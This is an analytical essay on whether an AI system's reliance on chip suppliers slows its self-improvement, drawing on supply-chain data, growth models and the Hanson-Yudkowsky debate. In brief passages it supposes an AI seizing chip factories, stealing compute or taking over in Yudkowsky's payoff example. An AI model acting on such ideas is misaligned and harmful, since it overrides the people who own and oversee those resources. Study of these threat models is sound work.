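# Does dependence on existing hardware producers limit how fast AI can improve?

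## What an AI developer has to buy, and why it might matter

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build AI models by running very large calculations on specialised chips, and they run more calculations every time somebody uses the finished model. The computing capacity available to a developer is usually called compute. None of these companies manufactures its own chips. They rely on outside firms to print, package, assemble and power the hardware, and most of those firms rely on suppliers of their own.

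This reliance bears on a prediction the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. He argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument is about design, but faster chips must also be manufactured, and a handful of firms, most of them in East Asia, own the factories. So a self-improving AI, meaning an AI system or a population of them that does much of the work of producing its more capable successors, may have to buy chips from these firms and wait for them. Or it may get most of what it wants from better software on chips that are already running, in which case its suppliers hardly matter for a while.

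### One chip, from design to data centre

NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, owns no chip factories. Its *2026 Annual Review* (2026) explains that it hires suppliers for every phase of manufacturing, which spares it the cost and risk of running plants. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, covers NVIDIA and three other large American designers, AMD, Google and Amazon. Epoch AI notes that Google gets design help from Broadcom, and that Amazon's chip subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, gets it from Marvell and Alchip. The think tank MacroPolo names Cadence and Synopsys as sellers of the software engineers use to draw the circuits.

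The next step is lithography, or printing. A machine shines light through a mask that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, shrinks the image onto a light-sensitive silicon disc (the wafer), then shifts the wafer slightly and prints again. The most intricate layers of the most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML says in its *Strategic report* for 2025 that it is the only manufacturer of EUV machines in the world. Older deep-ultraviolet machines print most of the other layers, and ASML competes with Canon and Nikon to make those. ASML in turn has 5,100 suppliers, which provide about 80% of its bill of materials, and it lists its dependence on a few makers of single-source parts among its business risks. The German technology site heise online reports in *Lithography systems* that ASML can raise its output only gradually and depends on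 firms such as Zeiss, which makes optics, and Trumpf to do so.

The lithography machines belong to foundries, companies that make chips to other firms' designs. The largest, TSMC of Taiwan, prints the advanced-node wafers (wafers processed with the newest manufacturing technology) for the leading AI chips; NVIDIA also names Samsung as a foundry. TSMC puts its 2025 capacity at more than 17 million wafers, counted in 12-inch equivalents. That figure includes older generations of technology as well as the newest, and most of the plants it covers are in Taiwan.

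A processor needs memory that can keep up with it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed close beside the processor, and three firms make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Joining the memory to the processor takes advanced packaging, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS, the processor and the memory stacks sit side by side on a thin silicon layer with very short, dense wiring. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the final products.

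The servers go into a data centre, which the AI developer may own but often rents from a cloud company. A data centre needs land, electricity, cooling and network equipment, and NVIDIA's letter to shareholders names Schneider Electric, Siemens, Vertiv and Trane Technologies among its partners for this part. The letter also lists the trades that build a data centre: electricians, pipefitters, welders and ironworkers.

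Some of these purchases are goods, some are capital and some are expertise, and money can buy more of some than of others at short notice. Wafers, memory stacks and electricity are goods, which plants produce continuously and the next stage of production uses up. Fabs (chip factories), EUV machines, power stations and data centres are capital, which somebody has to build before the output of goods can grow. A finished chip is a good to NVIDIA and capital to the developer who runs it for years. NVIDIA's own purchasing shows the limits of what money can buy quickly. When demand is growing, the company may place orders it cannot cancel, pay premiums or put down deposits to secure its suppliers' future capacity.

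Expertise is harder to see because the buyer pays for it as part of the price of a chip. Much of it is the knowledge of individual people. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes a support engineer in Chandler, Arizona, who starts at seven in the morning by reading what went wrong on customers' machines in the previous twelve hours. Such machines can run around the clock only because people like this are available. Expertise can also be lost. ASML still supports the PAS 5500, a lithography machine from the early 1990s, and this involves recovering documentation and reverse engineering, partly because the engineers who knew the machine are retiring. If a company can lose knowledge of its own product, a newcomer with the drawings would be missing a good deal. But ASML also expects to rebuild what it lost, which suggests that missing expertise can be recovered.

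The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures market concentration at every layer with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a standard index from competition policy. It squares each firm's percentage market share and adds up the results, so a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American regulators treat a market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

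| Layer | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| EUV-class lithography | 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of leading AI models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

AI developers compete with each other far more than their suppliers do. A high concentration score is only weak evidence of market power, because it may just mean that the best firm won. Akimitsu answers that each of these layers is a step buyers cannot avoid. He adds that a higher price for an input far up the chain barely raises the cost of the final product, so the main threat is losing the input altogether. That seems right for gallium, a metal whose production one country dominates, but less so for memory, which Epoch AI estimates is the largest component cost in an AI chip. He also finds that the concentration in minerals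 comes from refining rather than from where the deposits are. Gallium is a trace by-product of aluminium ore, so other countries could in principle build the capacity to produce it.

### Where suppliers enter the feedback loops

AI could speed up its own progress in more than one way, and these ways depend on different suppliers. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops in which better AI does work that produces better AI.

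| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Delay before the gain feeds back | What it needs from outside firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering inside AI companies | About 3 months to train a new leading model; less for improvements after training | Power and upkeep for chips it already has |
| Chip technology | Research and design at firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | Many months to fit new technology into factories and print a stock of chips | Foundry, memory and packaging capacity for each new generation |
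| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work, done by robots | Years to build new fabs | Equipment, materials, land and energy, until robots can supply them |

Forethought expects AI to automate the loops in the order shown in the table. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can record their own staff at work and train on the data. Chip research is harder for AI to learn because the specialists learn by apprenticeship and work at other companies, and many of the experiments are physical. Chip production includes manual tasks across the whole supply chain, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress.

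If the software loop is strong enough by itself, AI progress speeds up even with a fixed stock of chips, which is called software-only acceleration. Forethought argues that control would then lie with whoever owns the existing chips and the best algorithms, probably in the United States and possibly in a single company. TSMC and ASML would matter less, since they would have been paid for their part in making those chips long before. They would become important again when the software gains ran out, or sooner if AI research turns out to need many more chips for experiments.

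The chip-technology loop does depend on suppliers, but to varying degrees. A new NVIDIA design can often go into production without delay on existing equipment. An improvement from ASML has to be built into a new machine, which a chipmaker must install before it can print anything. Even a new design needs a foundry willing to make it. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment (2026)*, which proposes automating the invention of chip designs, acknowledges that foundries give their largest customers priority and that memory, packaging and testing complicate the path to market. It recommends using older manufacturing technology, reserving capacity early and buying standard memory and packaging. These steps would make it easier to get a place in the queue but would not remove the queue, since standard HBM comes from the same three firms.

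Chip production has the longest delay, and the best-known estimate of it comes from C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman. He was responding to Elon Musk's announcement of TeraFab, a project to make chips for Musk's own companies and a rare case of a large buyer trying to become a maker. Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to bring into mass production, as Focus Taiwan reported in April 2026. He told analysts there were "no shortcuts," according to SemiWiki. Wei has an incentive to make chipmaking sound difficult to a potential rival, but he also runs more advanced fabs than anyone else, and his total of three to five years is consistent with Forethought's less precise estimate of "years".

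Forethought thinks the slowest step need not set the pace. The fast loops run first, and the better AI they produce could then shorten the slow ones, for instance by inventing quicker ways to build a fab. In one of its scenarios, a rapid software phase does this. In another, software gains fade early and further progress depends on new chips and factories, so progress starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and accelerates later. The scenarios differ in how far software gets before it needs new hardware.

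### What "constrain" can mean

People who say that AI depends on its suppliers usually mean one of three things, each of which can be true while the others are false. The first is that a self-improving AI must buy chips because it cannot make its own, or could do so only at absurd cost. The second is that buying chips spreads money and technical knowledge to other people as AI advances. The third is that having to buy chips slows the AI's improvement.

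Having to buy hardware does not necessarily slow an AI's improvement or transfer knowledge to suppliers. An AI that had to buy every chip could still improve quickly for a year on the chips it bought last year, and a memory order brings SK Hynix revenue without giving its engineers any of the buyer's knowledge. An AI that produced everything itself would still have to wait while its own fabs were built, so a delay of several years doesn't prove that dependence on others caused it. Whether buying slows progress depends on the alternative. Buying from TSMC is slow compared with getting chips on request, but very fast compared with building a second TSMC from nothing.

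The word "constrain" is similarly ambiguous. Suppliers might impose a ceiling on capability, a level that an AI could never pass with the hardware it can get. They might slow growth, so that the AI reaches the same level in 2032 instead of 2029. Or they might influence who gets the capability without changing the total, as when a foundry serves its largest customer first. Epoch AI says that shortages of chip components can have the last two effects, holding back the growth of compute and affecting who gets access and at what price. Supply was short in 2026, which is good evidence of a limit on growth but is not, by itself, evidence of a ceiling.

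### Substitutes and complements

Whether scarce chips slow an AI down depends largely on whether something else can replace them. If a bakery runs out of butter, the baker can use margarine and the cakes come out slightly worse, so butter and margarine are substitutes. If the bakery has one oven, hiring ten more bakers does little, because the oven holds only so many loaves. Bakers and ovens are complements, and the scarcer of the two limits output. Most real pairs fall in between. Even a clever baker with one oven can partly make up for the shortage by scheduling the oven better, baking through the night and replacing some products with ones that need no baking.

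Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. In the standard model, where σ is constant, output has an upper bound when σ is below 1 and one input stays fixed, no matter how much of the other is added. When σ is above 1, enough of the abundant input can make up for any shortage of the scarce one.

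The parts of an AI chip are very close to pure complements. According to Epoch AI, processors, memory and packaging are all necessary. Spare processors without memory yield no extra chips. It is much less certain whether thinking and compute are complements. A self-improving AI would have many copies of itself to propose and check ideas, but perhaps only a fixed number of chips on which to test them. If thinking can easily replace compute, the suppliers lose most of their influence over the pace of progress. If it can't, the fixed stock of chips limits how much research gets done each month. Even then, research results accumulate, so the AI could go on improving for a long time, only more slowly than its supply of ideas would allow.

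## The argument that a self-improving AI would trade rather than build alone

An AI that needs more chips than it has can buy them or learn to make them. Long before the choice arose, several economically minded writers argued that it would buy them, and that this would tie its progress to everyone else's. They made a good case that trade is the better option, but a much weaker one that a trading AI cannot get far ahead of its suppliers.

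### Slower partners and the division of labour

In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted that people would soon create superhuman intelligence, and that the world might change beyond recognition within months or even days of its arrival. In a 1998 reply, the philosopher Max More was sure that AI would reach human level but doubted that such rapid change would follow. He argued that a superintelligence trying to change anything physical would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. He gave the example of office computers, which businesses used for decades before anyone could see much gain in productivity, because firms first had to reorganise their work around the machines.

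More allowed that purely intellectual advances might be less constrained, and he made an exception if advanced robotics and molecular manufacturing arrived before superintelligence. Purely intellectual advances include most of what people now call software-only acceleration. More was writing about how fast a superintelligence could remake the world, and an AI could be slow at that while getting better very quickly at AI research on chips it already had.

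In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), the economist Robin Hanson suspected that futurists picture a self-sufficient future because human minds took shape before people relied on widespread trade. For most of human history, a tribe of a few dozen people came close to autarky, producing nearly everything it needed. In the last few thousand years, and especially the last few centuries, people specialised, and shops now sell goods made far away from parts made somewhere else again. Specialists who work near each other are so much better at improving their speciality that the gains far exceed the cost of transport. Hanson thought futurists overlooked this when writing about space colonies, household factories and programs that improve themselves. He noted that hardly anybody wants a self-sufficient colony in Antarctica, even though it would be easier to build than one in space.

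Hanson argued against the idea of a local singularity in AI, in which one small group advances so fast that it outgrows the rest of the world. For that to happen, progress in the group's technology must depend only on earlier progress in the same technology, the group must be able to keep producing advances at will, and the technology must be enough by itself to dominate everything else. Hanson knew of no technology that met these conditions. He gave chips as an example of one that doesn't, because smaller circuits keep getting harder to design and the industry copes because a richer world can spend more on the problem. Software running on a fixed stock of chips comes closer to his conditions than anything he had seen in 1999, since its developers need little from outside until they want more chips.

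Showing that people believe a forecast because of bias doesn't refute it, since they could still be right. Hanson makes a better argument at the end, where he writes that small isolated groups are getting more capable, but small groups that trade are too, and they stay well ahead. He also concedes that autarky is physically possible, so his conclusion is a prediction about whether anyone would find it worth the cost, and it would change if the costs did.

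### Hall's moving break-even point

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall put numbers on this argument in *Singularity, part 3*, a February 2009 essay for the Foresight Institute. He argues that an AI needs capital, power and space like any other enterprise. Unless someone provides these for free, it can reinvest no more than its profit margin, which he sets at 10%. That is far more than the share of Americans who work in fields related to the mind. Hall estimates that 1% of Americans are scientists or engineers and that 1% of those work in such fields, which makes 30,000 people, or one in 10,000.

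Hall then argues that the AI does better by specialising, whether or not it is an expert in hardware. If it isn't, it should do whatever it does best and use the money to buy better chips. If it is, it should design hardware for the market full time and buy its software improvements from others.

Hall uses Moore's Law, the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double every couple of years, as a general rate of improvement in computing. He supposes that the 30,000 researchers improve AI at the same rate, which he puts at 0.6 a year. The rest of his arithmetic assumes that this rate compounds continuously, so a quantity growing at rate r for t years multiplies by e^(rt), where e is about 2.718. Each researcher's share of the rate is 0.6 ÷ 30,000, or 0.00002 a year.

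A single human-level AI that worked only on improving itself would grow at a rate of 0.00002 a year and take about 35,000 years to double its ability. Hall recommends that it instead work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year, which would double its ability in about 14 months.

The AI might still plan to switch to building alone later. If it grew at 0.6 a year by buying, it would match the output of 30,000 researchers after ln(30,000) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 17 years, and it could then improve itself as fast as the market could improve it. Hall argues that this would never happen, because once a human-level AI costs less than a person, everyone else, including Intel, can employ such AIs too, and the outside research workforce also grows at the rate of Moore's Law. After t years the AI has grown by a factor of e^(0.6t), but the outside workforce has grown to 30,000 × e^(0.6t), so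 the ratio between them stays at one to 30,000. The AI therefore never reaches the break-even point, and in Hall's words, "you'll always be better off buying."

He adds that the conclusion survives large errors in his estimates, and given his premises it does. If the AI reinvests everything and 300 researchers, rather than 30,000, are enough to produce Moore's Law, its growth rate working alone is still only 0.002 a year. That is a doubling time of about 350 years, compared with 14 months.

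The word "always" has less support, because the ratio stays constant only if the AI and the outside workforce grow at the same rate, as Hall assumes. If the AI grows faster, the time it takes to catch up is ln(30,000) divided by the difference between the two growth rates. A difference of 1 a year closes the gap in about ten years, and a difference of 5 in about two. Hall has shown that an AI should keep buying from its suppliers if it improves no faster than they do, but people who expect an intelligence explosion expect it to improve faster.

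### From 30,000 workers to five billion

Hall also tried a case more favourable to rapid growth, which he called fanciful. The 30,000 researchers create an AI that can do their jobs, make 30,000 copies, resign, and leave their salaries to pay for rented servers. The servers get cheaper at the Moore's Law rate of 0.6. According to Hall, the few existing studies had found that software improves about as fast as hardware, so he adds another 0.6 for the AIs' improvements to their own programs, for a total of 1.2.

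Over ten years the workforce grows by a factor of e^12, about 163,000, so the 30,000 workers become the equivalent of 4.9 billion, which Hall rounds to 5 billion. His description of the growth as "approximately 300% per year" is loose, because the workforce multiplies by e^1.2, or 3.3, each year, an increase of about 230%. He also says that after two years each human equivalent of processing power is doing 11 times as much programming as a person could. But 11 is e^2.4, the growth of the entire workforce, including its extra hardware. Better software alone would make each unit of processing power about 3.3 times as productive over those two years.

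The ten-year figure depends heavily on the rate of 0.6. Hall may have taken it from a common version of Moore's Law, in which doubling every eighteen months works out to 59% growth a year. But 59% annual growth is a continuous rate of only 0.46, and when both rates are doubled to account for software, the gap between the results after ten years is very large.

| Hardware trend | Combined continuous rate | Growth per year | 30,000 workers after ten years |
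|---|---|---|---|
| Hall's 0.6 (doubling in 14 months) | 1.20 | 3.3-fold | 4.9 billion |
| Doubling in 18 months | 0.92 | 2.5-fold | 310 million |
| Doubling in 24 months | 0.69 | 2-fold | 31 million |

A more serious problem is that Hall's own figure for a researcher's productivity conflicts with his claim that 1.2 is an upper bound on how fast AI could improve itself. If each researcher adds 0.00002 to the rate of software progress, the 30,000 AIs contribute 0.6 on the first day. A year later there are about 100,000 of them, and they should be contributing about 2.0, but Hall keeps the figure at 0.6 for the whole decade. If the rate rises with the workforce, as the productivity figure requires, the calculated number of AIs becomes infinite after about 14 months.

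An infinite workforce is implausible, so each researcher's contribution presumably shrinks as the easy discoveries run out. But Hall's constant rate requires it to shrink in exact proportion as the workforce grows 163,000-fold, and he gives no reason why it would. He does give good reasons to expect growth below 1.2: most technologies follow an S-curve, and processors, memory and disks improve at different speeds, so the slowest of them sets a limit. These reasons can't rule out growth faster than 1.2 in the years before the limits take effect, though.

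His fanciful case is also far from solitary self-improvement. Half of the growth comes from servers that other firms make and rent out, and half from software the AIs write for themselves. AI companies in 2026 work in much the same way.

### What comparative advantage proves

Beneath Hall's advice lies the principle of comparative advantage, which economists credit to David Ricardo. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. What counts is how much of one product each has to give up to make another. Take an AI and a chipmaker with these invented weekly outputs:

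| | Programs, if it makes nothing else | Chips, if it makes nothing else | Programs given up for each chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Chipmaker | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Suppose an AI can make ten chips or write 100 programs in a week, while a chipmaker can make five chips or write five programs. The AI is better at both jobs, but it still gains by trading. Making a chip takes it as long as writing ten programs, and the chipmaker would gladly trade a chip for four. If the AI trades 20 programs for the chipmaker's five chips, it spends a fifth of the week writing the programs and the rest making eight chips. It ends up with 13 chips, three more than it could have made alone, and the chipmaker gets 20 programs instead of the five it could have written.

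If the AI becomes a hundred times as productive at both jobs while the chipmaker stays the same, it can make 1,000 chips a week alone or get 1,003 with trade. Trade still helps, as the principle guarantees, but the benefit has fallen from 30% to 0.3%, and the AI now makes nearly everything itself. The principle doesn't determine how fast either party grows or how much of the AI's supply comes from trade.

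The AI in the example already has a chip factory of sorts, but a real AI would start without one. Making its first chip would take several years and a great deal of money, so buying beats building by a much wider margin than 30%. The margin narrows as the AI gets better at physical production, but the principle can't be used to predict how quickly.

The argument also covers only trading for hardware and building it. An AI that could seize a chip factory or poorly secured computers would have a third option.

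### The argument with Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Hanson debated these questions with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in a long exchange of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very suddenly.

Hanson began with the test case of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in the 1960s led a team that planned to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up without having come close to dominating anything. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few great ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

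Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because better computers did little to improve the thinking of the people who designed them. But he granted that Engelbart had also depended on Intel for chips and on the power company for electricity. A firm can't improve the hardware it buys, he argued, so its gains compound only through the work it does itself, and doing more in-house gives it a better chance of pulling ahead of other firms. He borrowed the symbol k from nuclear physics for the average number of further improvements that each improvement sets off. The process grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1.

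The two men therefore agreed that dependence on suppliers holds back a local takeoff, but disagreed about whether an AI would stay dependent. Yudkowsky gave the example of a modern computer sent back to 1950. He thought its owner could not have conquered the world with it, because nobody could have copied it without a chain of chip factories. A machine that could manufacture anything, including itself, would be different because it would contain its own supply chain. He added that self-sufficiency comes in degrees, so a system might make 99% of itself and still have to wait for one expensive computer chip.

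Hanson replied by reposting extracts from his essay on autarky on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In the comments he pointed out that a fully automatic factory can still depend on others. Different groups might each automate one stage of production and ship parts to one another, much as they do now. A few days later he added a reason for expecting large central plants to survive. When a plant processes bulk materials, its output grows with its volume while its cost grows roughly with its surface, so cost rises as output to the power of two-thirds. A plant twice the size costs about 1.6 times as much, which makes each unit about a fifth cheaper. Transport costs, variety and speed of delivery favour small local plants instead. Hanson argued that the balance could go either way and that no general law supports the assumption that production would become local.

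Yudkowsky offered the computer as a counterexample. Although sending data costs almost nothing, an ordinary computer did its hard work on its own processors rather than on specialised machines elsewhere. Hanson answered that computing and manufacturing were each adapted to present conditions, and that nobody knew how those conditions would change.

The next dispute was over whether AIs would trade knowledge with one another. Yudkowsky doubted it. In 2008 a programmer could obtain databases of chess games but couldn't buy what another program had learned and plug it into a new one, because every research group built its system differently. He argued that an AI could apply an improvement to its own code far more easily than it could sell it to an AI with a different design, so the gains would stay with the AI that made the improvement. He thought humans would be even worse off, like a country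 that can't adopt any new technology and in which nobody can invest.

This led him to Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which he observed would, taken literally, imply that nobody should ever be unemployed. People are unemployed because employers have to train and supervise workers, check their results and trust strangers. An AI that thought thousands of times faster than a person would not spend what felt to it like a year explaining a problem to somebody who would probably get the answer wrong.

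That is a strong objection to the hope that people will always be able to sell their thinking to a superintelligence, but it applies much less to chips. A buyer of wafers does not need the foundry to understand what the chips are for, and can test them on delivery. Dealing with TSMC costs very little compared with replacing it. An AI might therefore stop hiring human researchers years before it stopped buying from human-owned factories.

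Yudkowsky also considered an AI that takes over instead of trading. In his invented example, an AI gets a payoff of 10 if it shares its technology and trades, and 1,000 if it takes over everything. He said that an AI with hostile goals and a decisive lead would take over. Hanson replied that an AI that sees itself in a total war will naturally fight, but that any new technology can look like a total war if each side expects the other to treat it as one. He wanted a separate argument that AI gives the leader an exceptional advantage. He had listed dependence among firms as one of the things that keep winners from taking all the gains, because a firm that needs inputs from others shares its gains with them.

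The strongest reply to the economic case is that an AI could get more computing power through ordinary trade. Yudkowsky described an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then gets ten thousand times as much computing power, perhaps by theft, or perhaps by finding a service with unlimited demand, renting computers with the proceeds and using only half of them to keep earning money. He guessed that the extra power might make its research only ten times faster. Even so, the planned changes would take five years, and every later improvement would have ten thousand times as many processors to work on.

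This AI does what Hall recommends. It sells what it is good at and buys its hardware, and it improves faster because of the purchase. An Overcoming Bias reader had made a similar point in the comments on Hanson's repost. He wrote that the worry was a company such as Google, which takes what it needs from the rest of the world and keeps part of what it builds to itself, rather than an isolated group. Such a company gives up only the profit it could have made by selling its private tools. Hanson contrasts a lone tribe with a trading world, but a firm that buys openly and shares selectively fits neither description. It can lead the field as long as its secret improvements are worth more than the lost profit.

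### Premises that have aged

Hall relied heavily on how badly computers wrote programs. In *Self-improving AI* (2007), he predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Two years later he argued that if writing code were easy for AI, simple assistants would already have transformed programmers' work, and they had not. By 2026 AI systems write much of the code at the companies that develop them, so this evidence no longer supports his argument. The argument could still rest on his remark that the hard part of programming is deciding what a program should do. Its strength would then depend on how much of the research an AI can direct as well as carry out.

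Hall's assumption of a single AI is also out of date. In 2007 he estimated that only the world's ten or so largest supercomputers could run a human-level AI, and that each would roughly match one ordinary person. He thought unlimited self-improvement would need a community of AIs as able as research scientists, and he expected the work of building one to slow progress. A developer can now run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow, so once one copy can do research, the developer needs only enough chips to run the community. This greatly weakens the comparison between an AI improving itself alone and accountancy, and makes the 30,000 copies that Hall called fanciful the case worth studying.

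He also assumed that a fixed salary buys more computing every year, but the chip shortage of 2026 shows that it may not. Although a shortage slows growth through trade, building alone remains unattractive because a newcomer's first fab would take years to produce anything.

The premise that has held up worst is that Intel improves as fast as the AI. In 2009 Intel both designed and manufactured its processors. An AI chip now passes through many separate firms, and all of them have to improve before the buyer gets the full benefit. Hall expected suppliers to keep up because they would employ the same cheap AIs as everyone else. That requires the AI's developer to sell them its best system promptly, and better thinking to turn quickly into better factories. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky addressed the second requirement by asking how much the next generation of chips would have been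 delayed if Intel's engineers could use only the computers of 1998. If the answer is "not much", giving the engineers a superb AI might not speed them up much either, and software would improve faster than hardware. The AI would then have the growth advantage that Hall's constant ratio rules out, but it would still have no better source of chips.

Hanson's forecast for software was wrong. In 1999 he expected many specialised programs to be collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build one that could pass for human in conversation. Developers instead went straight to general-purpose models that converse, translate and write code. His view of manufacturing has held up far better, since chipmaking has grown more specialised, and ASML's monopoly is the extreme case.

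Yudkowsky's side of the argument has fared no better. In 2008 he said that nobody could buy ready-made learning, but it is now a routine product, and many developers publish trained models for others to adapt. He also remarked that AI's heavy computation was not being sent from the user's machine to distant specialised processors, and now it is. He described a path on which programmers push an AI smoothly up to average human ability while it contributes little to its own improvement, and said that this would count against him to some degree. Progress up to the mid-2020s looked much like that. He would answer that the test comes when AI does most of the research itself. AI's share of that work is now rising.

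AI companies have so far bought computing power from other firms rather than building their own hardware, as Hall argues a self-improving AI would. They pay for it with a great deal of investors' money and with the income from selling their models' work by the month or by the request. Musk's TeraFab project is the conspicuous exception.

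## Growth models in which AI research needs both chips and thinking

Hall advised a lone AI to earn money and buy hardware rather than improve itself. Researchers can use a growth model to find the best mixture of the two. Several have built such models to study whether progress accelerates, settles at a steady rate or fades when better AI helps produce still better AI. Their answers differ mostly because they make different assumptions about the supply of chips and how well thinking can replace them.

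### Dividing effort between software and hardware

In Ben Hoffman's *Modeling Intelligence as a Project-Specific Factor of Production*, an AI's intelligence I depends on software S, which the AI itself is best placed to improve, and hardware H, which it has to buy. At every moment the AI spends a share s of its thinking on software and the rest on earning money for hardware. Software grows at a rate of b·I·s and hardware at a rate of c·I·(1 − s), where b is the software that one unit of thinking produces and c is the hardware it can pay for.

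Hoffman assumes that intelligence rises with X = S^α · H^β, where S is software and H is hardware. A 1% rise in software raises X by α per cent, and a 1% rise in hardware raises it by β per cent.

To find the best share, compare what a unit of thinking adds to the growth rate of X in each use. Spent on software, it adds αb/S. Spent on hardware, it adds βc/H. If one of these is larger, the AI should put all its effort there until the two are equal. After that it has to keep them equal, so S and H must stay in the ratio αb to βc, and new software and new hardware must arrive in that ratio too:

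b·s : c·(1 − s) = αb : βc

The b and c cancel, which leaves s/(1 − s) = α/β, or

s = α/(α + β).

When α equals β, the AI spends half its effort on its own software and half on earning money for chips. The price of hardware is part of c, which drops out of the result. If chips cost twice as much, the AI ends up with half as many for the same amount of software, but it divides its time as before. This is because S^α · H^β has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so when the price of chips rises by 1%, the AI buys 1% fewer and its spending does not change.

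Hoffman then lets outside conditions improve, so that the AI's pay could rise as the world gets richer or chips could get steadily cheaper. The best share is still α/(α + β), though the AI accumulates more hardware relative to its software. He also lets the AI borrow. Since outside money can buy chips but not private algorithms, the AI shifts its own effort towards software as it borrows more. With α equal to β, it works only on software once outside money covers half of all the resources going into its improvement. Today's AI companies roughly fit this pattern, since they raise much of their computing budget from investors and use their own staff and models to work on algorithms.

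Hanson contrasts a lone tribe with a trading world, but this leaves out the firm. An AI that follows this rule is like a firm because it buys its hardware and can keep its software to itself. Hoffman adds that if the leading projects share or license their algorithms instead, anyone with enough money can assemble a leading AI, and a single winner is unlikely.

Hoffman says that progress is exponential when α + β equals 1, reaches infinity in a finite time when the sum is above 1, and is slower than exponential when it is below 1. That holds if intelligence equals S^α · H^β. Both stocks are then proportional to the AI's accumulated effort, so intelligence rises as accumulated effort to the power α + β, and effort accumulates at the rate of intelligence. But his opening example is I = ln(S·H), with α and β both equal to 1, so by his rule intelligence should reach infinity in a finite time.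 With the logarithm, though, doubling both software and hardware adds about 1.4 to intelligence however large it already is, and each doubling takes twice as much effort as the last, so intelligence grows ever more slowly. The logarithm changes the growth results but not the best split of effort, because whatever maximises X also maximises ln X.

### When buying raises the price

Hoffman assumes that hardware prices follow an outside trend and that the AI's own purchases never push them up. This is reasonable for a small customer, but much less so for a company that buys a large share of the world's AI chips. Including the effect would add one term to his equations.

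If the price of hardware rises by η per cent each time the AI's stock of it grows by 1%, the stock grows only as total spending to the power 1/(1 + η), and β/(1 + η) replaces β everywhere. The results below are for α and β both equal to one half, which gives exponential growth at a fixed price.

| Price response η | Best share of effort for software | Sum of exponents | Growth of intelligence over time t |
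|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | Exponential |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.83 | As t^5 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.75 | As t^3 |

As chips become harder to buy, the AI shifts towards software, which is a partial form of self-sufficiency. Its growth has no ceiling, but it becomes slower than exponential, with a smaller percentage gain each year.

If suppliers cut their costs at a steady rate h, the AI's growth also settles at a steady rate, β′h/(1 − α − β′), where β′ = β/(1 + η). In the last row of the table, this rate is exactly h, so the AI improves at the same pace as its suppliers. Hall assumed something close to this when he let the AI and the outside workforce grow together. Here it follows because the price responds to the buyer, and the result would fail if η were close to zero.

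The size of η depends on how long suppliers have to react. When every factory is full, extra money mostly bids up the price, but over five years it can pay for new factories.

### Research as a mixture of experiments and labour

More hardware makes Hoffman's AI more intelligent directly. AI companies also use chips to find better algorithms, because researchers have to run experiments to learn which ideas work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this into an equation for the yearly improvement in algorithms:

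improvement in A = θ · A^φ · F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, measured by how much a given amount of compute can do with them, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. At φ = 1, a fixed research effort produces the same percentage gain every year, and below 1 the percentage gain shrinks. F is research effort, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for effort wasted when many people work on the same problem at once.

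Effort F combines research compute K with labour L, meaning all the thinking that goes into research:

F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, where σ is the elasticity of substitution and γ is the weight on compute. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, so economists use its limit there, K^γ · L^(1−γ), which has the same form as Hoffman's X.

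Whitfill and Wu then suppose that an AI can fully replace a human researcher. The company can run A·K_inf/c copies of it, where K_inf is the compute set aside for running models and c is the compute that one copy needs. Better algorithms let the company run more copies on the same chips, and the added labour improves the algorithms further. To see whether this loop can produce explosive growth without more compute, they hold all compute fixed.

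The answer depends on the total exponent on A. If A improves at a rate proportional to A^n, its percentage growth rate rises with A only when n is greater than 1.

| σ | Effect of adding labour while compute stays fixed | Condition for a software-only explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Effort approaches a ceiling | φ > 1 |
| Equal to 1 | Effort rises as labour to the power 1 − γ | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
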